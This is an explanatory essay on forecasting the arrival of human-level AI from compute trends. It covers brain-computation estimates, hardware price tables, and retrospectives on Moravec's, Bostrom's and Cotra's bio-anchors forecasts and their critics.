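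The price per task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens. Suppose an old model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 20,000 on a task, while a new one costs $5 per million and uses 100,000. The price per token halves, but the price of the task rises from 20 cents to 50 cents. If both models generate 50 tokens per second, the wait for an answer also grows from under 7 minutes to 33 minutes.

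Serial speed is the hardest to infer from the other measures. A provider can make tokens cheaper by serving more users at once on the same chip, which may slow each user's reply. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. These figures help in estimating how many agents could run at once, but not how soon any one agent will finish.

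For most buyers, the useful number is the price of a task completed at the quality they need, including the cost of failed attempts and checking. They can measure this today and again in six months, then calculate g from their own work.

### Computers the size of a brain

Forecasters have no working human-level AI program to measure, so they often use the brain to estimate how much computing power one would need. Bostrom calculated an upper figure of about 10^17 operations per second by multiplying 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal. Moravec got 10^14 by comparing the retina with robot-vision programs that do similar work, then scaling up to the whole brain. Bostrom thought redundancy might explain the difference, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise.

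In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith reviewed several methods of estimating how much computing power it would take to match the brain's performance. He thought 10^15 FLOP per second was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and that there was less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10^21.

Grace (2015) describes two extremes. At one, the brain uses simple methods, so anyone with enough hardware could soon build something about as good as a brain with a little experimentation. At the other, the brain relies on undiscovered methods, and replacing them with brute force would take "unimaginable warehouses of hardware", so merely matching the brain's computing power would be almost irrelevant. She thinks the truth is probably somewhere in between, in which case the arrival of hardware that powerful would help estimate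 when human-level AI will arrive but wouldn't settle the date.

Her table of prices, extended here, shows how little the brain alone narrows the date. The fourth column assumes that 10^15 operations per second, about one H100, rent for $3 an hour. The last gives the wait until the hardware costs $100 an hour, if its price falls by a factor of 1.3 a year:

| Estimate | Operations per second | Price per hour in 2015 | Price per hour at the assumed rent | Further wait |
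|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10^14 | $3 | $0.30 | None |
| Ray Kurzweil, futurist | 10^16 | $1,000 | $30 | None |
| Bostrom's upper figure | 10^17 | $10,000 | $300 | 4 years |
| Simulated spiking neurons | 10^18 | $100,000 | $3,000 | 13 years |
| Detailed electrical activity | 10^22 | $1 billion | $30 million | 48 years |
| Chemistry inside the cells | 10^25 | $1 trillion | $30 billion | 74 years |

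The last three estimates come from Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 study of what it would take to copy a brain at different levels of detail. A program that only has to do the same work as a brain might need far less computing power.

Forecasters can also disagree about how much a computer as powerful as a human brain is worth. Moravec thought that machines with human-like performance would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. Grace puts the threshold at about $1 million, because a computer that lasts three years and replaces a worker paid $50 an hour would earn roughly that much. If computing power per dollar grows by a factor of 1.3 a year, this disagreement alone shifts the date by 26 years.

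Grace also points out that if human-level hardware arrives and nothing happens, we can rule out the view that hardware is overwhelmingly important. On the lower estimates of the brain's computing speed, this has already happened. Training GPT-3 took about as many operations as a brain running at 10^15 operations per second performs in ten years, and GPT-3 was far from a human-level mind. If the brain needs 10^17 operations per second, the same training run equals only about five weeks of brain activity, so we can conclude much less from it.

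Larger training runs have brought large gains on tasks that nobody knew how to program, so hardware has plainly mattered. But we can't tell from estimates of the brain's computing power how much more hardware the remaining problems will take.

### Whether hardware or software arrives last

Suppose researchers know how to build a human-level system before they can afford to run one. Their first demonstration might do an engineer's job well but cost $100,000 an hour. People would use it only where an answer was worth that much, and everyone else would have some warning. If engineers charge $100 an hour, the system's price would have to fall 1,000-fold to match them. That would take 26 years if only hardware improved, or about three to four years at the rates in *The Price of Progress*.

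If software is the last part of human-level AI to arrive, the chips to run it will already exist, and people could run the first human-level program cheaply and in large numbers soon after somebody wrote it. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg examined this case, which they called a software-limited singularity, in a 2010 paper. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom alone shipped AI chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. Those chips could run 2 million human-level workers if each needs 10^15 operations per second, but only 20,000 if each needs 10^17.

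This distinction is less clear for systems produced by training. Generating a token takes about a third as much computation as training on one. The computation used to train GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens could therefore have generated 900 billion, enough for nine million books of 100,000 tokens each. The real number would be lower because generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does. Still, a company with enough hardware to train a human-level system would probably have enough to run many copies of it, even if a shortage of hardware had delayed the training.

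Many copies would not necessarily make progress fast. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* lists a July 2026 report which found that limits on parallel work could hold back progress even with millions of virtual researchers. The thousand slow copies of one mind have the same problem.

The systems of 2025 and 2026 show parts of both patterns. New abilities have often been expensive at first. Gundlach and colleagues report that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its model o3, at its highest setting, on the puzzles in an earlier version of the ARC test. If that price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, it would be between $30 and $120 after two years. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* argues similarly that, although new and harder tasks are expensive to run, the cost of any fixed capability falls fast. It is a reply to the philosopher Toby Ord, who expects the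 rising cost of longer reasoning to weaken AI progress.

Compared with human wages, though, even new abilities are often cheap. The research organisation METR rates models by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. Redwood Research estimates that the best models attempt tasks of this length for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share hasn't risen as the tasks got longer. For a job that a person would do for $1,000, that is $30 per attempt, or $60 per success. If someone paid $100 an hour also spends an hour checking each attempt, a success costs $260. This is still well below $1,000, so price is no longer the obstacle for many such tasks.

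The quality of AI models' work often limits their practical use. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that led its capabilities index, on real tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

For work that models can already do, the pattern is closer to hardware arriving last, with prices that start high and fall rapidly. For work they still fail at, the missing part seems to be software or training, and the stock of chips keeps growing in the meantime. How much warning employers get would depend on the price of the first success. A model that met Epoch AI's standard at 100 times the cost of an employee would take two to three years to become competitive if prices kept falling at recent rates, while one that met it at 3% of the cost would be competitive immediately, so falling prices would give no warning.

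## Checking the method against past forecasts

Since the 1970s, forecasters have predicted when human-level AI will arrive by estimating how much computing power the brain has and when computers will match it. Several of the predicted dates have passed. We should check the hardware and AI predictions separately, because computers can reach the predicted power on time without human-level AI arriving.

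### Moravec's changing dates

In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) lists his own forecasts and his reasons for changing them. In 1974 he estimated the brain's computing power at 10^12 operations per second, by comparing its switching operations with those of computer circuits. AI laboratories' computers then ran at 10^6. But transistor prices were falling 100-fold per decade, and Intel had begun to sell a whole processor on one chip. He thought a million such chips linked together could supply the power in about ten years for a few billion dollars, with an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme.

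By the end of the decade it was clear that nobody would. Moravec then expected a supercomputer with enough power in about 20 years, if AI received as much effort as weapons laboratories did. In the mid-1980s he gave up on that too. He used the retina to make a new estimate of 10^13 operations per second, and expected a $10,000 computer to reach that speed by 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he scaled up from the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger. This raised the requirement to 10^14 operations per second. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) predicted cheap machines of that power in the 2020s.

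His date therefore moved by about 40 years because he used a larger brain estimate and a much cheaper machine, not because computers improved more slowly than he expected. On his 1974 trend, prices fall 100-fold per decade, so a requirement 100 times higher adds ten years. Cutting the price of the machine from, say, $3 billion to $1,000 adds another 32. Counting from 1984, the two changes give 2026, which is close to his later forecast.

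Readers disagree about whether Moravec predicted AI itself or only the hardware for it. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky presents Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* as a forecast of strong AI in about 2010. In the comments, the AI researcher Paul Christiano called this a misreading and quoted a passage in which Moravec dates only the hardware. Moravec predicted there that a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10^13 operations per second before 2010 and that a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. Another reader found the phrase "Human equivalence in 40 years" in the book, which points to 2028. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from a forecasting group, also describes Moravec as predicting human-level AI for 2010, and says he later revised the date to 2040.

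The 2010 forecast was wrong if it referred to AI, but the hardware it predicted arrived years earlier. Moravec reports that by 2004 Virginia Tech had linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured their combined speed at more than 10^13 operations per second.

### Other forecasts, and what happened

In 1997 the fastest supercomputer performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. Bostrom estimated that the brain performs between 10^14 and 10^17, which were six and sixteen doublings away. Assuming a doubling every 12 to 18 months, he expected supercomputers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper figure between about 2015 and 2024. He added that AI researchers might wait up to another decade for access to such machines. He also argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the 21st century.

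According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Ray Kurzweil has repeatedly said that by 2029 an AI will be able to do everything a human can. In 1990 he predicted that a computer would win at chess by 2000, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. But chess was an unusually easy case, since programs that played well already existed and improved predictably with speed. In 2010 Kurzweil rated his own predictions 86% accurate, but some independent estimates were much lower.

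AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) estimated when computing power equal to a brain's would cost no more than a human worker. It put the brain at 1 to 34 × 10^16 FLOP per second. Human labor at $100 an hour, around the clock, costs about $2.6 million over three years, roughly the life of a computer, so hardware would need to deliver 0.4 to 13 × 10^10 FLOP per second per dollar of its price. Cheap hardware in 2017 delivered 0.3 to 30 × 10^9. If hardware per dollar improves by a factor of 1.16 each year, the slowest rate considered, the waiting-time formula gives dates from 14 years in the past to 41 years in the future. After weighing wider and narrower estimates of the brain, AI Impacts gave a 30% chance that such hardware already existed, a 45% chance that it would arrive by 2040 and a 25% chance that it would arrive later.

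| Forecast | What was forecast | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974 | 10^12 operations per second, with an Apollo-scale effort | About 1984 | Nobody paid for it |
| Moravec, late 1970s | Brain-scale supercomputer, with an effort like the weapons laboratories' | Late 1990s | The fastest machine passed 10^12 by 1997, but not for AI |
| Moravec's 1988 book | 10^13 for $10 million | Before 2010 | Reached by 2004 |
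| Moravec's 1988 book | 10^13 for $1,000 | By 2030 | Reached by about 2017 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 in a cheap machine | 2020s | Roughly reached, counting graphics cards |
| Bostrom, 1997 | 10^14 in the best supercomputer | 2004 to 2008 | Reached in 2005 |
| Bostrom, 1997 | 10^17 in the best supercomputer | 2015 to 2024 | Reached by 2018 |
| Bostrom, 1997 | Superhuman AI | By about 2033 | Still open |
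| Kurzweil | AI that can do everything people can | 2029 | Still open |
| AI Impacts, 2017 | Brain-level hardware at a worker's cost | 30% by 2017, 75% by 2040 | Depends on the brain estimate |

The last entry shows how little a hardware date can settle. With H100s renting at $3 an hour, $100 an hour buys about 3.3 × 10^16 FLOP per second, which is three times the low estimate for the brain and a tenth of the high one.

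The hardware forecasts did well, except for those that depended on special funding. Human-level AI did not appear when supercomputers reached 10^13 or 10^14 operations per second, but this is weak evidence against the method because AI researchers did not have those machines. Moravec had expected that they would not, asking why anyone would tie up a rare $20 million computer to imitate one person when millions of people were available.

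AI Impacts reasoned from its own figures that if hardware mattered far more than software, human-level AI should arrive within a few decades or should have arrived already. It took the fact that human-level AI had not yet arrived as some evidence against giving hardware so much weight.

### Was Moravec right about the 2020s?

Useful general-purpose AI appeared in the decade Moravec named. In *Reflections on 2025*, the AI researcher Samuel Albanie (2025) treats this as vindication of Moravec. He calls the view that AI progress comes down to computing power the "Compute Theory of Everything" and traces it to Moravec's 1976 essay. He once spent months designing vision networks with built-in knowledge about images, and in early 2021 a simple system trained with far more compute overtook them. He particularly emphasizes Moravec's claim that AI improves at the pace researchers get faster hardware.

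The hardware forecast holds up fairly well. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a $1,600 graphics card from 2022, performs about 8 × 10^13 ordinary floating-point operations per second. Running GPT-3 at 50 tokens per second takes about 1.8 × 10^13, so a computer as powerful as Moravec specified is fast enough to run a useful language model.

The RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, about 4,000 times less than Moravec thought a brain-like machine would need. He estimated 100 terabytes because computers had always had about one byte of memory for each operation per second.

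The argument that Moravec's date was right by coincidence is based on the computation needed for training. GPT-4 took roughly 3 × 10^25 operations to train. A machine that performs 10^14 operations per second would need about 9,500 years to do that, and finishing in three months would take nearly 40,000 such machines. Moravec did foresee that factories would train programs on large computers and copy the results into cheap robots, but he suggested supercomputers only about 1,000 times as powerful as the robot's own computer. Training GPT-4 on one of those would have taken nearly ten years. Modern AI therefore arrived in the 2020s partly because companies began to spend enormous sums on training, and his calculation did not include that spending.

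Later measurements also undermine Moravec's check on his brain estimate. Deep Blue's chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running at 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Kasparov played about equally well, and Moravec found it plausible that a person could apply a thirtieth of the brain's power to chess. But by Hippke's measurements, Stockfish would need only 68 MIPS to play at Kasparov's level. By the same reasoning, Kasparov would have used less than a millionth of his brain's power. Because that share changes by a factor of 44,000 when a better program replaces Deep Blue, the match could not confirm how much computation a brain does.

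*The compute theory of everything* (2026), a blog post about Albanie's essay, accepts that AI needs enough compute but argues that compute alone isn't sufficient. It argues that the design of language models is limited, and cites AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, as an example of what combining a neural network with step-by-step search can do. Moravec's record doesn't show which view is right, because nobody tested the effects of the hardware and the new methods separately.

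### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy corrected the omission of training. It asked when somebody could afford to train a transformative AI system, meaning one with effects as large as the Industrial Revolution's. Scott Alexander's review *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) explains the method, which has four steps:

1. Estimate how much compute the training would take with the methods of 2020.
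2. Estimate how fast better methods reduce that amount.
3. Estimate how fast the compute that a developer can afford grows, from hardware prices and willingness to spend.
4. Find the year in which the affordable amount reaches the required one.

The first step uses the biological anchors. The lowest is the computation a brain performs during a human lifetime, about 10^24 operations (10^15 per second for 30 years). The highest is the estimate of 10^41 for evolution. Most of the weight went to anchors in between, which are based on training a neural network about as powerful as a brain.

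Those middle anchors depend on how long the network must work before anyone can tell whether it did well. Suppose the network performs 10^15 operations per second and needs 10^13 training examples. If an example lasts one second, training takes 10^28 operations. If it lasts an hour, the total is 3.6 × 10^31, and if it lasts a year, about 3 × 10^35. Cotra gave each anchor a probability and combined them.

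If training needs 10^12 times the effective compute of GPT-3, and effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the waiting-time formula gives a wait of about 22 years from 2020. Cotra's model gave a later date, with a median in the early 2050s, partly because it assumed that spending could not keep growing fast for decades. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky rejected the method in 2021. He wrote that the arrival date of AI depends on the hardware available, on what researchers know, and on how much hardware AI requires given that knowledge. Forecasters can plot the hardware on a graph, but they can hardly measure the knowledge and know almost nothing about the requirement. The brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would use that to predict the power consumption of the first human-level machine. Averaging several anchors does not help, in his view, if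 none of them has anything to do with how people will build AI.

He gave a reason to expect a chip to need fewer operations than a brain. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain makes up for slow serial steps by running enormous numbers of them in parallel. A chip that performs 1,000 steps in a row can imitate 1,000 simultaneous steps, but simultaneous steps generally can't replace a sequence in which each step depends on the one before.

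Yudkowsky also thought that estimates of required compute based on today's methods would mostly be too high, because researchers look for the way to reach a goal that uses the fewest resources, and knowledge accumulates. Cotra's model allowed for this by halving the required compute every two to three years. Yudkowsky replied that, applied to the past, such a rate would imply that researchers could reproduce any result of 2021 with the methods of 2006 and about 50 times the compute, which he found absurd. The later experiments by Gundlach and colleagues support him by showing that the advantage of a new design can grow with scale, which a fixed halving time leaves out.

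In the discussion under the essay, Carl Shulman gave a good defence of counting compute. He argued that computing power had grown by many factors of ten, while the human effort spent on AI had grown by only a few, so compute deserved the most attention in a forecast. Another participant asked whether any amount of scaling could make a chatbot like the 1960s program ELIZA competitive with GPT-3. A third, Mark Xu, suggested that each method has a range in which extra compute helps, and that new methods mainly extend that range. If so, trends in compute can remain informative as long as researchers keep finding the next method in time.

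### Alexander's review of the forecast

By February 2026, Alexander thought a date in the 2050s was no longer plausible, although most of Cotra's assumptions had held up. Companies had built the huge data centres she expected, and more compute had brought better AI. He argued that the main mistake was the growth rate of effective compute. Cotra, and Tom Davidson in a later version of the model, expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold, from a 3.6-fold increase in compute multiplied by a threefold gain from better methods.

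Cotra assumed that methods would improve by only about 30% a year. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown, who had found a gain of about 70% a year in their study of AlexNet. She lowered that rate because she thought researchers could improve directly on a narrow test but not on a transformative system that nobody has built. Alexander thinks the AlexNet rate was too low, because progress is slower on easy tasks where researchers have already found the obvious improvements.

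The waiting-time formula shows how much each error matters:

| Assumption | Yearly growth in effective compute | Wait for a factor of 10^12 | Date, counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original forecasts | 3.6 | 22 years | 2042 |
| Correct only the progress in methods | 8.4 | 13 years | 2033 |
| Correct both compute and methods | 10.7 | 12 years | 2032 |

Readers could have spotted the weak number in advance, because Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends". The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed this out at the time. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, complained that the model used single values for such rates instead of ranges. As a result, the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those most forecasters now favour.

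Alexander took the growth figures from John Crox's 2025 report card on Davidson's model, which used data from Epoch AI. He writes that Davidson's model gives about 2030 with the right inputs. But Crox calculates that correcting growth from about 2.5-fold a year in the original model to about 12-fold, with no other changes, moves full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034.

The rest of the change comes from the compute requirement, which Crox cut from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 operations. He based this on a guess that late-2024 systems could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, which he admits is hard to support with data. At 12-fold annual growth, the cut moves the forecast more than three years earlier. The 2030 date therefore depends partly on a new judgement of how much compute AI requires, a quantity Yudkowsky said nobody could estimate.

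Alexander also says that whether tasks take a second or a year matters little on a scale of twelve factors of ten. By the figures above, the difference adds seven and a half factors of ten, or about 13 years at the growth Cotra expected. His better defence is that the high and low anchors roughly cancel, so keeping only a brain-sized network with tasks of hours to days would barely change the result. He acknowledges that this may have been luck.

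### Did the method fail?

One critic of the review answers that a forecast should be judged by whether it was correct, and that Cotra's was not. The critic is not reassured that the average agreed with the most plausible anchor, because the same process also produced the absurd anchors. The critic also argues that progress came from the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. GPT-5 took at most about ten times as much compute to train as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken about 100 times as much as the one before. Much of the improvement came instead from letting models reason for longer before they answer.

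Alexander accepts that longer reasoning changed the trend in 2024, but thinks the change was too small to count as the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected. He gives Yudkowsky credit for a different argument, that AI would arrive before 2050 either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because researchers found something better in the meantime.

One defender of Cotra added that longer reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't replace larger training runs for long. But Redwood Research estimates that models do long tasks for about 3% of the human cost, which is evidence against that argument.

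Both sides have a point about longer reasoning. It was not a new paradigm in the way the aeroplane was, because the networks and the basic training procedure stayed much the same. But Cotra's model predicts ability from training compute, and whether a trained model succeeds can now depend on how long it runs and what software surrounds it. Anyone repeating her calculation today would have to include both factors.

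Human-level AI has not arrived, so neither side can yet compare the forecast with the event. "Twenty years too late" means later than people in 2026 expect, and if their expectations are wrong, the verdict on Cotra will change too. The record does show that forecasters predicted hardware much better than they predicted progress in methods. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* credits hardware-based forecasting with a "surprisingly good track record" compared with what others were probably saying at the time, but it no longer uses the brain to estimate the computing requirement and instead extrapolates the length of the coding tasks that models can complete.

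### The forecasts of 2026

In February 2026, Alexander placed most current forecasts between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Individual forecasters often give wider ranges. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind the AI Futures model, gave a median of mid-2032 for AI that can do all of an AI company's coding, with a 10% chance that it arrives by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it arrives after 2085.

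Small differences in hardware progress explain little of this spread. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy estimated that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, that increase takes 3.9 years. Chips that improved by a factor of 1.4 a year instead of 1.3 would shorten this by less than two months. If spending stopped growing, but chips kept improving and better methods tripled effective compute each year, the increase would take nearly 7 years. With better chips alone, it would take 35. Forecasters who agree with Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* that more compute is the key to progress can still disagree by decades, depending on how long they expect companies to keep buying more compute and researchers to keep finding better ways to use it.
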